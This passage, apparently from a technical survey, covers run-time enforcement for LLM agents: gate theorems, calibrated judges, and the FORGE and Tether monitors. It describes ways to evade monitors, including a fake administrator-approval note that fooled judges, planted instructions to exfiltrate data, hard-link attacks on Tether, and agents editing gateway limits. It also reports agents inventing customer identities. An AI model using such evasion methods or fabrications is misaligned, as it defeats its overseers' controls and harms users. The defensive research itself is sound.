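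These agents' actions carry data, such as a recipient and an amount, so infinitely many actions are possible. Ray therefore uses automata with finitely many states, registers that store values such as a user's identity, and counters that can keep a separate total for each recipient. The gate may also query a fixed set of yes-or-no facts whose answers are always right. For a rule like "never email personal data to a stranger", only an error-prone judge can answer the queries, and Ray analyses this case separately.

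Ray's Theorem 1 applies to any policy that permits at least one run. It shows that a gate of this kind can enforce the policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the same kind can recognise the prefixes that are still acceptable.

One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks exactly those actions that would move the automaton into a bad state. Every violation of a safety property involves such an action, so the gate prevents all violations and never blocks an agent that complies.

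Conversely, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then there is a violating run whose every prefix could still be continued into a compliant run. If the agent proposes this violating run one action at a time, a transparent gate must allow each action, because the same actions could begin a compliant run, which the gate must not block. The gate therefore allows the entire violating run, so it is not sound. Making the gate's decisions partly random doesn't help.

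This half of the proof needs a small correction. Ray formally defines a sound gate as one that never lets through a prefix that no continuation can make comply with the policy. The rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed has no such prefixes, so a gate that allows everything would count as sound under this definition. The argument works if soundness also requires every infinite run that the gate lets through to satisfy the policy, as Ray assumes when discussing the payment rule.

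Ray's Proposition 1 uses that rule to show that edit automata can enforce more than gates can. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate must decide immediately. If it blocks the payment, it may interfere with an agent that was about to confirm. If it allows the payment and the agent then reads files forever, the money has been spent without a confirmation. An edit automaton avoids both problems by waiting, which a gate cannot do. Replacing the payment does not help the gate either, because an equivalent payment is just as irreversible and a different action alters a compliant run.

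A team can often avoid the difficulty by changing the rule or the tool. For example, a gate can enforce "no payment before its confirmation", which is a safety property, by storing one bit per payment. The team could also split the payment tool into a reservation, which the bank can cancel, and a final transfer, which the gate allows only after the confirmation.

### A daily cap for each recipient

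Another of Ray's rules says that transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a cap *c* in a day. The gate keeps a running total for each pair of recipient and day. It allows a transfer of *v* dollars if the total so far plus *v* is at most *c*, and then adds *v* to the total. With a cap of 200 dollars, a sequence of proposals might go as follows:

| Proposed transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
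|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 120 dollars to Ada | 0 | 120 | allow |
| Monday, 100 dollars to Ada | 120 | 220 | block |
| Monday, 100 dollars to Ben | 0 | 100 | allow |
| Monday, 80 dollars to Ada | 120 | 200 | allow |
| Monday, 1 dollar to Ada | 200 | 201 | block |
| Tuesday, 100 dollars to Ada | 0 | 100 | allow |

The blocked transfer of 100 dollars does not count towards Ada's total, so the later transfer of 80 dollars can go through. On Tuesday the gate starts a new total instead of resetting the old one. The date must come from a clock that the agent cannot influence, because otherwise the agent could put tomorrow's date on its transfers. The gate must also reject negative amounts, which would lower the total.

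The cap limits only how much an agent can send to each recipient in a calendar day. An agent can therefore send Ada 200 dollars just before midnight and another 200 just after. It can also send 200 dollars each to 50 recipients, for a total of 10,000 dollars in one day. A hostile agent might well do that with 50 accounts controlled by one person. To prevent this, the team needs another counter for the total sent to all recipients, which Ray's automata can also provide.

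A team with many such rules will want software that checks them for mistakes before the agent starts work, including whether each rule can ever block anything. Ray's Theorem 6 shows that no algorithm can answer this for every rule if rules may use two counters that can go up, go down and trigger different behaviour at zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so one can write a rule that simulates a given program and forbids something only if that program halts. An algorithm that decided whether the rule ever forbids anything would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The gate could still enforce this rule, because it only has to simulate one step of the program for each action.

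Theorem 7 describes a narrower set of rules for which the check is always possible. In these rules, counters only go up, each comparison is between one counter and fixed numbers, and the totals for different recipients do not affect one another. In the example, amounts are in whole dollars and all totals above 200 are equivalent, so the checker has to distinguish only 202 values (0 to 200, and "more than 200"). It also needs to examine only one recipient, because every recipient's counter follows the same rule. The check is in the complexity class PSPACE, so it needs a manageable amount of memory but may take a very long time for large sets of rules.

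These restrictions still allow spending caps, quotas, the rule about revoked access and the rule that a user must log in before seeing data. They exclude a cap that refunds can replenish, because its counter would have to go down. They also exclude comparisons between counters, because the difference between two rising totals can fall, which makes the check impossible again.

Basin and colleagues studied how to decide whether a monitor can enforce a given policy. If a finite automaton can describe the policy, an algorithm can decide this and construct the monitor if one exists. No general algorithm exists for policies that need a context-free grammar, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

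### Blocking bad actions and finishing the task

A gate that refuses every action is sound, but nobody would use it. Transparency rules out such a gate, but it protects only an agent whose proposed actions already comply. Neither soundness nor transparency covers what the agent does after a justified refusal. It may find a permitted way to do the job, repeat the forbidden action or give up.

Blocking most unsafe actions does not ensure that agents complete their tasks safely and correctly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this gap the *verifier tax* and treats it as the most important empirical finding on enforcement. In the study it cites, an enforcer blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. According to the survey, agents whose actions were blocked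 looked for other unsafe routes to the same goal. The survey rates the certainty of the finding as "Very Low" because nobody has replicated the figures.

The original study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), reports different results. It tested two fairly small open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A *verifier* judged whether each proposed action complied with the policy. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. After a rejection the agent could revise its proposal, but after three rejections in one turn the system carried out the last proposal anyway. The table gives the percentage of tasks that succeeded, with and without a verifier that had the policy rules in its prompt.

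| Model and task | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier | Unsafe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0 | 0.6 | 21.2 | 20.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one did not reduce it in any of the four settings, so blocking cannot explain the low figures. The verifier also did not block every bad action, since some tasks still ended in unsafe success. The 94% figure comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where about a fifth of all tasks still ended this way. The rule about the third rejection explains little of this, because it applied in only 28 episodes, and counting those as failures changed the outcome of one.

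Most violations in the shop involved invented customer or order numbers. In one run without a verifier, a customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted the identity. No refusal by a verifier had prompted the agents to do this, so these violations don't support the survey's account of agents driven to unsafe detours. Sah and colleagues propose a program that checks whether each identifier has appeared in an earlier tool result. This requirement is a safety property, and a gate that stores the identifiers could enforce it without a language model's judgement.

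Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" mainly to mean the extra computation. With the planning and checking stages, the system processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text a language model reads and writes. Blocking was also weakly associated with failure. Counting both safe and unsafe successes, episodes with a rejection and no other error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for episodes with neither. Harder tasks may have drawn more rejections, which could explain the difference.

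Exact rules and stronger models give better results on the same benchmark. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a formal language to write rules about the order of actions. For example, the agent may open an order only after it has successfully looked up the customer, and only if the order exists and belongs to that customer. A solver checks each tool call while the model is still producing it. If the call would break a rule, the system makes the model generate another until one complies or it reaches a retry limit.

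All actions then complied with the formal rules, and the agents completed more tasks compliantly. The rate of compliant completion rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Qwen3-32B, a weaker open model, gained more, rising from 25.5% to 53.3% on the shop tasks. Reddy and colleagues offer one explanation for such gains, based on their own airline gates. A forbidden change can silently corrupt the database so that the task can no longer succeed, and blocking the change prevents this.

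*The Detour Is the Danger*, a 2026 paper, includes an experiment in which an agent combines database tables. Without enforcement, the agent went ahead before it had fully checked its access rights. Blocking alone prevented this but left the task unfinished. When a trusted source followed a blocked action with guidance on permitted alternatives, some models completed the task safely much more often, but the benefit varied between models.

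Some rules require the agent to do something later, and blocking individual actions cannot ensure that it does. For example, one benchmark requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards. A gate can block a write that lacks some earlier step, but it cannot make the agent read the file after writing it. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that examines the agent's whole plan before execution and requires the read-back to occur on every path by which the plan can finish. This uses information about future actions, which Schneider's monitors do not have. On that benchmark, the system completed between 9.3% and 18.6% of tasks, depending on the model, with no violations. The best unguarded agent completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% excluding runs that broke a rule. Checking the plan still cannot guarantee that it finishes, because the server could lose power between the write and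 the read-back.

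## Rules whose violation has to be judged

A gate can enforce a spending cap by comparing numbers, and the rule about revoked access by recording one event. The rule "Send no personal data to strangers" is harder to enforce. The gate can look up the recipient in a list of approved addresses, but no list shows whether a message contains personal data. A pattern search finds phone and card numbers but misses "the colleague on the third floor who has been off sick since March", which identifies someone without a name or a number.

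The rule "Use the GPUs only for the assigned job" has the same difficulty. An enforcer can check which account started a program and how long it ran, but a training run and a program that mines cryptocurrency both keep a GPU busy with arithmetic, and one script can do both. Allowing only programs on a fixed list would stop most of a coding agent's legitimate work, because the agent writes new programs all day.

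Enforcing such rules requires a *fallible judge*, a classifier or language model that decides, with some error rate, whether an action breaks the policy. In Ray's model, the judge scores each proposed action, and the gate blocks the action if its score reaches a threshold.

### Two error rates

The *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that the gate allows, and the *false-block rate* is the share of compliant actions that it blocks. How common violations are does not affect either rate, but it does affect their practical consequences.

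Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are violations, and the judge has a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 2%. The expected numbers are:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Compliant actions | 199.8 | 9,790.2 | 9,990 |

Fewer than 5% of the blocks are correct, so a person who reviews them sees about 21 false alarms for every real violation. For half to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. If the judge's misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten violations gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A team might accept that risk if a violation wastes GPU hours, but not if it leaks a customer database.

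### The limit on what a threshold or wrapper can achieve

Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks. A result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 gives the best possible exchange between the two. Suppose a judge sorts actions into three ratings:

| Rating | Share of violations | Share of compliant actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 2% | 40 |
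| Medium | 15% | 18% | 0.83 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

A gate that blocks only high-rated actions has a miss rate of 20% and a false-block rate of 2%. Blocking medium-rated actions as well lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 20%. Blocking a random share of the medium-rated actions gives rates in between.

Blocking ratings in order of their ratio of violations caught to false blocks, highest first, gives the fewest false blocks for any miss rate. If the gate lets a tenth of the high-rated actions through, it catches 8 percentage points fewer violations and reduces false blocks by only 0.2 points. Making up those 8 points by blocking medium-rated actions adds 9.6 points of false blocks.

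The general proof has the same structure. Let *p*₁(*x*) and *p*₀(*x*) be the probabilities of information *x* for violating and compliant actions. Let φ\*(*x*) be the probability of blocking under a rule that blocks wherever *p*₁/*p*₀ exceeds some number *k*, and φ(*x*) the same probability under any rival rule. Then for every *x*

(φ\* − φ) · (*p*₁ − *k* · *p*₀) ≥ 0,

because φ\* is 1 where the second bracket is positive and 0 where it is negative. Summing over all *x* shows that the first rule's advantage in violations caught is at least *k* times its excess in false blocks. If the rival misses no more violations than the first rule, that advantage is zero or negative, so the rival has at least as many false blocks.

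Ray applies this to gates. The lowest possible false-block rates at each miss rate form a curve, and no threshold or wrapper that uses the same information can get below it. A curve based on the judge's score limits every program that processes only that score, and a curve based on the text the judge reads limits every judge that reads only that text.

More information can help a judge tell violations from permitted actions, but only if the judge is capable enough to use it. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In each pair, the instruction behind one call came from the user, and the instruction behind the other came from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give orders under the test's policy. A judge that sees only the call has to guess. When the judges also saw where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) gave the unauthorised call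 the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. A 3B model scored 56.1%, and a 0.5B model stayed at 50%, the same as guessing.

### Setting the threshold from examples

*Conformal calibration* chooses a threshold without knowing the judge's true miss rate. The team collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them and sorts the scores. For a target miss rate τ, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)τ rounded down. With 199 examples and a target of 5%, *k* is 10, so the gate blocks every action that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest example.

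This works if the next real violation is *exchangeable* with the examples, meaning that every ordering of the 200 cases is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new violation is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. The gate misses it only if it is among the ten lowest, so the chance of a miss is 10/200, or 5%. This holds for any finite number of examples, however good or bad the judge is.

Ray extends this to a run of up to *H* actions. If the target for each action is δ/*H*, the chance that any violation gets through during the run is at most δ. For a run of 20 actions and a 5% limit, each action needs a target of 0.25%. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division by *H*, but then entire runs have to be exchangeable.

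When there are too few examples, *k* is zero and the gate has to block everything. A 5% target needs at least 19 known violations, and a 0.25% target needs 399. Blocking everything satisfies the certificate because the certificate limits misses but not false blocks. In one of Ray's smaller tests, the 0.5B judge met every target from 5% to 30% by blocking everything.

Ray also compared 23 judges on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that use tools. The judges scored 97 user tasks, which counted as compliant, and 35 attackers' goals, which counted as violations. The chance that a judge scored a random violation above a random compliant item ranged from 66.0% to 85.8%. Larger models were not consistently better. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, reached 81.3%, and no judge was demonstrably better.

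Ray then repeatedly split the items in half, calibrated each judge on one half and tested it on the other. At a 5% target, all 23 judges had to block everything, because calibration needs at least 19 violations and half of the 35 is only 17 or 18. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1.0% of the violations but blocked 78.0% of the legitimate tasks. With so few violations, *k* is 1 at this target, so a single violation with an unusually low score sets the threshold. At 20%, Gemma-2-9B missed 13.8% of the violations, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4%, so the data could not confirm that it met the target.

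These figures come from a single-author preprint that was under review when it appeared. The judges read only the instructions, without the surrounding conversation, and some of the attackers' goals look harmless on their own. The test shows how hard a certificate is to obtain when examples are scarce, but it gives little evidence of how well the same judges would do on real tool calls.

### What an average can hide

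The 5% in the certificate is an average over all the sets of examples the team might have collected and all the violations that might follow. The team has only one set, so its own miss rate may be higher or lower. With 199 examples, about one team in ten would get a threshold with a true miss rate above 7%.

In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) aim for a stronger guarantee that, with a chosen confidence such as 95%, the miss rate of the judge actually deployed is below the target. Their judges answer only "block" or "allow" and have no threshold to adjust, so they search for a better prompt instead. Testing many prompts makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so their simpler method divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the candidates. With 20 candidates and a 5% target miss rate, a prompt must be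 tested on at least 117 attack examples to pass, even if it misses none. If no prompt passes, the method returns none. The examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as the attacks the judge will later face.

Even a correct overall failure rate can hide where the failures are. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields of a tool call, such as the recipient, the payment account and the text of a message. It measures the share of all fields that an attacker changed and the controller let through. In one test, a controller with a 10% limit kept this share at 2.9% but let through every attacked *target* field, which determines where a message or payment goes. The many harmless fields lowered the average. If target fields make up 12% of all fields, even an overall limit of 1% allows a rate of about 8% among them.

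Rahman and colleagues' remedy is a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% limit for target fields, violations stayed at or below 0.3% for all six models tested. That result relied on a score that compares each field with the attacker's text, which a deployed detector would not have. Rare fields remain a problem. Credential fields had at most 22 calibration examples, so the lowest limit the method could certify for them averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. The researchers therefore pool credentials with other high-risk fields, which brings back some of the averaging.

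### How blocking changes later proposals

First, the certificate can lapse because of the gate's own decisions. Calibration examples usually come from an agent running unblocked. Once a gate refuses an action, the agent may propose something it would not otherwise have tried, and the judge may score these new violations differently from those in the calibration examples.

Ray shows that testing without a gate cannot determine how much this matters. Two agents can behave identically when nothing stops them but differently after a block, with one proposing something harmless and the other sometimes proposing a new violation. The judge has the same error rates on both agents' ungated logs, but the second agent needs more blocking for the same level of safety.

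If the team knows how the agent responds to a block, it can design the gate to account for that response. In a small model that Ray solved exactly, an agent makes a second proposal after a block. The second proposal always gets the same score, but its chance of being a violation is 60% if the blocked action scored high and 2% if it scored low. With the chance of an unsafe run limited to 5%, a gate that uses the first score when judging the second proposal blocks 0.55 compliant proposals per run on average. A gate that uses only the current score and the step number blocks 0.86, and one with the same score threshold at both steps blocks 1.14. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance for a real agent.

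Ray therefore also ran a 7B agent on AgentDojo with and without a gate, for 949 episodes in each condition:

| Judge in the gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7B model | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3B model | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The 3B judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, so the 3B judge only reduced task completion, from 26.4% to 16.3%. The improvement with the 7B judge could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the earlier comparison, did not help noticeably either. In the banking tasks, its strictest setting blocked 35% of calls, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

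In a further run, Ray compared gated and ungated episodes on the same 389 combinations of task and attack. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking steered the agent into them. That is plausible, but without a gate, attacks on these combinations succeeded 45 times in the first run and 38 times in the second, so some of the differences within pairs may be chance. Pairing two ungated runs in the same way would show how many.

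### How an adversary changes what the judge reads

The certificate also lapses if an attacker can influence the text that the judge reads, for example through prompt injection. Violations that the attacker has reworded to score low no longer resemble the examples.

Ray changed each of the 35 AgentDojo violations only by adding a 16-token note that claimed an administrator's prior approval. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 22.9% to 80.0%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive. Two of these, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed fewer violations with the note, though with 35 items that may be chance.

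Let η be the largest increase in the miss rate that any permitted change to the text can cause. Ray proves that the chance of a violation during a run is at most δ + *H*η instead of δ. A team that knows η can compensate by calibrating each action to the stricter target δ/*H* − η. But with a single action, a 10% limit and the 57-point increase seen with Gemma-2-9B, that target is negative, so the gate has to block everything. Testing particular notes gives only a lower bound on η, since the attacker may find a more effective one. Ray lists verifying an upper bound for reworded text as an open problem.

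Spending caps and the rule about revoked access do not have this weakness, because their gates do not use the text. Even when a rule needs a judge, it helps to use exact checks wherever possible. If the agent can send messages only to approved addresses, any personal data the judge misses can go only to those addresses.

### Forecasting violations

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), accepted at the peer-reviewed software engineering conference ASE 2026, instead uses probability to estimate whether an agent is heading towards an unsafe state. In this setting, a program can recognise the unsafe state exactly, such as when a household robot has been out of the kitchen too long while the stove is on.

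ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "stove on" and "agent in kitchen". It counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination of conditions to another. It uses these frequencies to build a *Markov chain*, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step, ProbGuard calculates the probability that the run will stay safe and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

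With GPT-4o mini as the household agent and no monitoring, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.38% of tasks. When the monitor halted the agent at any estimate below 90%, unsafe runs fell to 2.60% and completed tasks to 10.42%. In another mode, the monitor instead added a warning to the agent's prompt, which left 14.07% of runs unsafe and 47.74% of tasks completed. This is the 65.37% reduction in unsafe behaviour that Dantas and colleagues cite as evidence for enforcement at run time. But the agent can ignore the warning, so this mode counts as voluntary compliance.

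Wang and Wei also tested a self-driving system that does not use a language model. With a threshold of 30%, warnings came as early as 15.84 seconds before a violation, and safe runs set off no false alarms. Raising the threshold to 70% extended the maximum warning time to 38.66 seconds, but every safe run also set off an alarm, so an alarm did not help distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones.

ProbGuard guarantees that, with enough recorded runs, its estimated probability of staying safe is within a chosen margin of the true one, at a chosen confidence level. If the margin is 10 percentage points and the monitor calculates a 90% chance of staying safe, the true chance may be 80%, and the owner has to decide whether that is acceptable. A conformal certificate instead limits how often violations get through.

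Wang and Wei calculate that a margin of 10 points at 95% confidence requires between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs for the property the monitor checks. They used 30 per scenario, so their results are measurements without a certificate. The bound also does not cover a badly chosen set of conditions. If the danger depends on something the conditions omit, such as how full the pot is, more recordings will not correct the forecast. The recordings also predate deployment, so the chain does not describe how the agent behaves after the monitor interrupts it.

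## An enforcer that sees every action and cannot be altered

The gates and monitors described so far can block only the actions that reach them, and they are useless if the agent can edit their rules or switch them off. In 1972, James P. Anderson set out conditions for avoiding both problems in the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a record of what that program may do. The mechanism that carries out these checks must always be invoked, must be tamper-proof, and must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

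### The three requirements in the spending example

For the gateway from the spending example to be always invoked, it must hold the only copy of the API key. If another copy remains in an old log file, the agent may find it while debugging an error and write a script that bypasses the gateway. The gateway may then record $12 of spending on a day when the provider bills $300.

Now suppose there is only one key, but the gateway runs under the same user account as the agent. Every request still passes through the gateway, but the agent can change what the gateway allows. When its requests fail, it can trace the failures to a setting, change it from 50 to 500 and restart the gateway. It could also delete the file that stores the day's total. The agent could do either without malice, since coding agents routinely edit settings and restart services.

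The third requirement is that someone can verify the other two. Suppose the gateway has grown to support ten providers, several currencies and automatic retries. Two requests, each costing at most one dollar, arrive at the same moment when the total is 49 dollars. The program checks both against 49 before adding either cost, so it approves both, and the total can reach 51, over the limit. A careful reader could find this mistake in 300 lines of code but might well miss it in 30,000, and an attacker needs to find only one such mistake.

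### One tool call through FORGE

FORGE, a recent reference monitor for language-model agents, decides whether to allow an action by looking at everything that may have influenced it (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*). In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document that contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads a confidential file and then tries to send the email.

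The model produces a call to the email tool. FORGE has wrapped the function that the agent software uses to start its tools, so the call stops there before anything leaves the machine.

**Provenance record.** FORGE keeps an *event graph*, in which each message, tool call and tool result is a point, and arrows lead from each event to the events it may have influenced. A message from the model depends on every message in the model's context, so the email depends on both the supplier's document and the confidential file. The monitor waits until its copy of the graph contains the email's whole history, because otherwise it might decide before the record of the confidential file arrives.

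**Rule check.** The monitor collects facts about the action, the history in the graph and the identity of the user. It verifies that identity itself, so the agent's software cannot simply claim to act for somebody else. It then applies rules written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. In words, the rules for this case are:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
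- An event carries secrets if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries secrets.
- Deny an action that sends data outside, is tainted and carries secrets.

The first two rules are recursive, so they follow chains of influence of any length, including chains that pass through several agents. Despite the recursion, Datalog evaluation always finishes on a finite set of facts and gives exactly one answer.

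**Decision.** A single applicable denial overrides any number of permissions. If no rule applies, a default chosen by the operator decides.

**Execution.** FORGE passes a permitted call to the tool. For a web request, it can add the password or key at this point, so the agent never needs to hold it. If FORGE denies the call, the agent gets an explanation and can try something else.

The guarantee is that an action denied by the policy never executes if two conditions hold. The monitor must intercept every relevant action before it takes effect, and the facts it receives must accurately describe events and their dependencies. Palumbo and colleagues argue for this "by construction", without a machine-checked proof. The argument is short once the two conditions are assumed, so nearly all the difficulty is in meeting them.

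Under rules like these, a missing arrow in the event graph can let a forbidden action through, while an extra one can only cause needless blocking. FORGE also misses any action that avoids the functions it has wrapped. It covers the tool calls of several agent frameworks and two common libraries for web requests, so on the shared server it would intercept the command that starts the agent's script but not a raw network connection the script then opens. FORGE therefore suits agents with a fixed set of tools better than agents with an unrestricted shell.

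### What FORGE prevented and what it cost

Palumbo and colleagues tested the supplier scenario with GPT-4.1 mini. With only an instruction not to leak data, the agent sent out top-secret merger plans in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing under any of three policy settings and still completed a harmless version of the task every time. In another test, five cooperating agents needed a supervisor's approval to look up drug labels. Without enforcement, they made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 trials. With it, they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct.

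These tests are small. The larger one tested a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs, repeated five times. In every configuration below, the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence included in the benchmark. The figures are percentages.

| Additional defence | Attacks scored as successful | Attacks with a real effect | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
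|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 14.1 | 83.7 | 72.5 |
| Model preselects the tools | 3.1 | 3.1 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| FORGE, information-flow policy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 0.9 | 0.2 | 62.5 | 63.8 |

The first two columns differ because the benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's tool calls. The second column excludes attacks that FORGE blocked entirely. The information-flow policy forbids any consequential action once untrusted text is in the agent's context, which prevents much ordinary work. The provenance policy instead allows or blocks an action based on whether the user requested it and where its target came from. Agents complete nearly twice as many tasks under the provenance policy as under the information-flow policy, but their completion rate is still about 21 percentage points lower than with no additional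 defence.

Preselecting tools prevents most of the attacks at half that cost, but it relies on a model to choose the right tools and does not stop attacks that use a tool the task needs.

The attacks that still had an effect all worked through the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check in this setup, so they do not show a failure of the monitor itself.

The checks themselves take little time. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds in the monitor and 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent's side. Blocking an agent adds more time and expense, because the agent has to read the explanation and try again. In the drug-label test, the mean time per trial rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and the cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. On AgentDojo, the mean run took 5.93 seconds without FORGE, 7.70 with the provenance policy and 10.18 with the stricter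 one.

On τ²-bench, enforcement raised the average success rate of three advanced models from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the shop tasks. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 points on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview lost 1.5.

### Running a command before deciding on it

A shell command may start a program that starts other programs, and the command's text often does not show what they will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each command a trial run in a temporary layer over the file system, where the command can read the real files but its changes go to a separate place. A tracer records the command's *system calls*, the requests through which a program asks the operating system to open a file or use the network. A proxy holds outgoing network requests until the policy permits them.

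From these records, Tether infers a sequence of abstract actions of 11 kinds, such as reading, copying and uploading. Each file has a label for how confidential its contents are, and data keeps its label when it moves to another file. Suppose the agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential list of servers over it, and then issues the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload but denies the second, because the copying gave the report the server list's label. If the policy permits everything a command did, Tether makes the command's file changes permanent. Otherwise it discards them.

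Checking system calls applies the policy to the agent's script, because a program normally has to go through the operating system to access a file or open a connection. Tether blocks the few fast interfaces that avoid the usual calls. Tracing stops when the main command ends, so a program left running in the background could act unobserved. The policy can forbid such programs, but that also prevents some legitimate work.

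System calls show that a program read one file and wrote another, but not whether the output contains anything from the input. Tether assumes that it does, which avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms. For example, a text search across the whole disk opens every file, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them all.

### What the Tether proofs cover

Tether's policy engine is written in Lean 4, a programming language that also lets users write mathematical proofs and check them with a small program. Sistla and colleagues proved that adding permissive rules can never cancel a denial, that no other rule can bypass a policy marked as required, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves the recorded labels unchanged.

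They also proved seven properties of the particular policy they tested, which has 24 rules. One is that secret data never enters the agent's context. Part of the proof is simple enough to give here. Confidentiality labels are ordered Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Tether keeps a label *T* for the most confidential material the agent has read. When the agent reads a file *r* with label σ(*r*), the new value is

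*T*′ = max(*T*, σ(*r*)).

The policy permits the read only if σ(*r*) ≤ Sensitive. So if *T* ≤ Sensitive before a permitted read, *T*′ ≤ Sensitive after it. A similar rule covers data received from the network, and the other nine kinds of action do not change *T*. Therefore, no permitted action can raise *T* to Secret, and by induction, neither can any sequence of permitted actions. The full theorem also covers secret data that passes through copies and intermediate files.

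Sistla and colleagues used a language model to write such proofs. The model remains outside the trusted computing base because Lean's checker rejects a faulty proof, whatever its source.

All these theorems are about abstract actions. If a command uploads a secret file but Tether records only a harmless read, the policy engine will permit the upload even though it applies its rules correctly. Sistla and colleagues tested the inference from system calls to abstract actions but did not prove it correct. Their tests used randomly generated chains of file operations with known correct labels, carried out in many different ways.

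They also instructed an agent built on Gemini 3.8 Flash to get past the monitor in ten tasks. At first, 40% of the attacks succeeded. One gap involved *hard links*, which give a single file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attacks succeeded. The proofs about the policy engine did not prevent the early attacks, because the mistakes were in the part without proofs. The agent's eventual failure in ten tasks also shows little about how a more capable attacker, or one with more time, would do.

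### Results within Tether's scope

Tether blocked all 344 attacks in two collections of recorded coding and administration work, and it wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. For comparison, Sistla and colleagues ran Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed commands. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When they gave it Tether's policy, it stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs but caught 89.2% of the attacks. It missed attacks hidden inside scripts with or without the policy.

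The perfect score applies only to runs that Tether could trace and model completely. This excludes, for example, runs with background programs or database queries, though a stricter version of the policy can detect and block both without modelling them. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one collection and 22.1% in the other can be judged only by reading content. An agent that writes a subtle flaw into a file it is allowed to edit breaks no rule about files or networks, so no monitor of this kind will stop it.

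The false-alarm figure also needs some caution, because Sistla and colleagues refined the policy on benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. It may well block more on tasks it was not adjusted for. Their tracing tool, strace, slowed the experiments considerably, and they propose replacing it with a faster mechanism in the operating system's kernel.

### What each design has to trust

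*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a third design, software that lets other applications include an agent while keeping control of its permissions. For each tool call, the software decides whether to allow it, deny it or ask a person. The paper claims no formal guarantee but lists the design's assumptions in unusual detail.

| | FORGE | Tether | Agentao |
|---|---|---|---|
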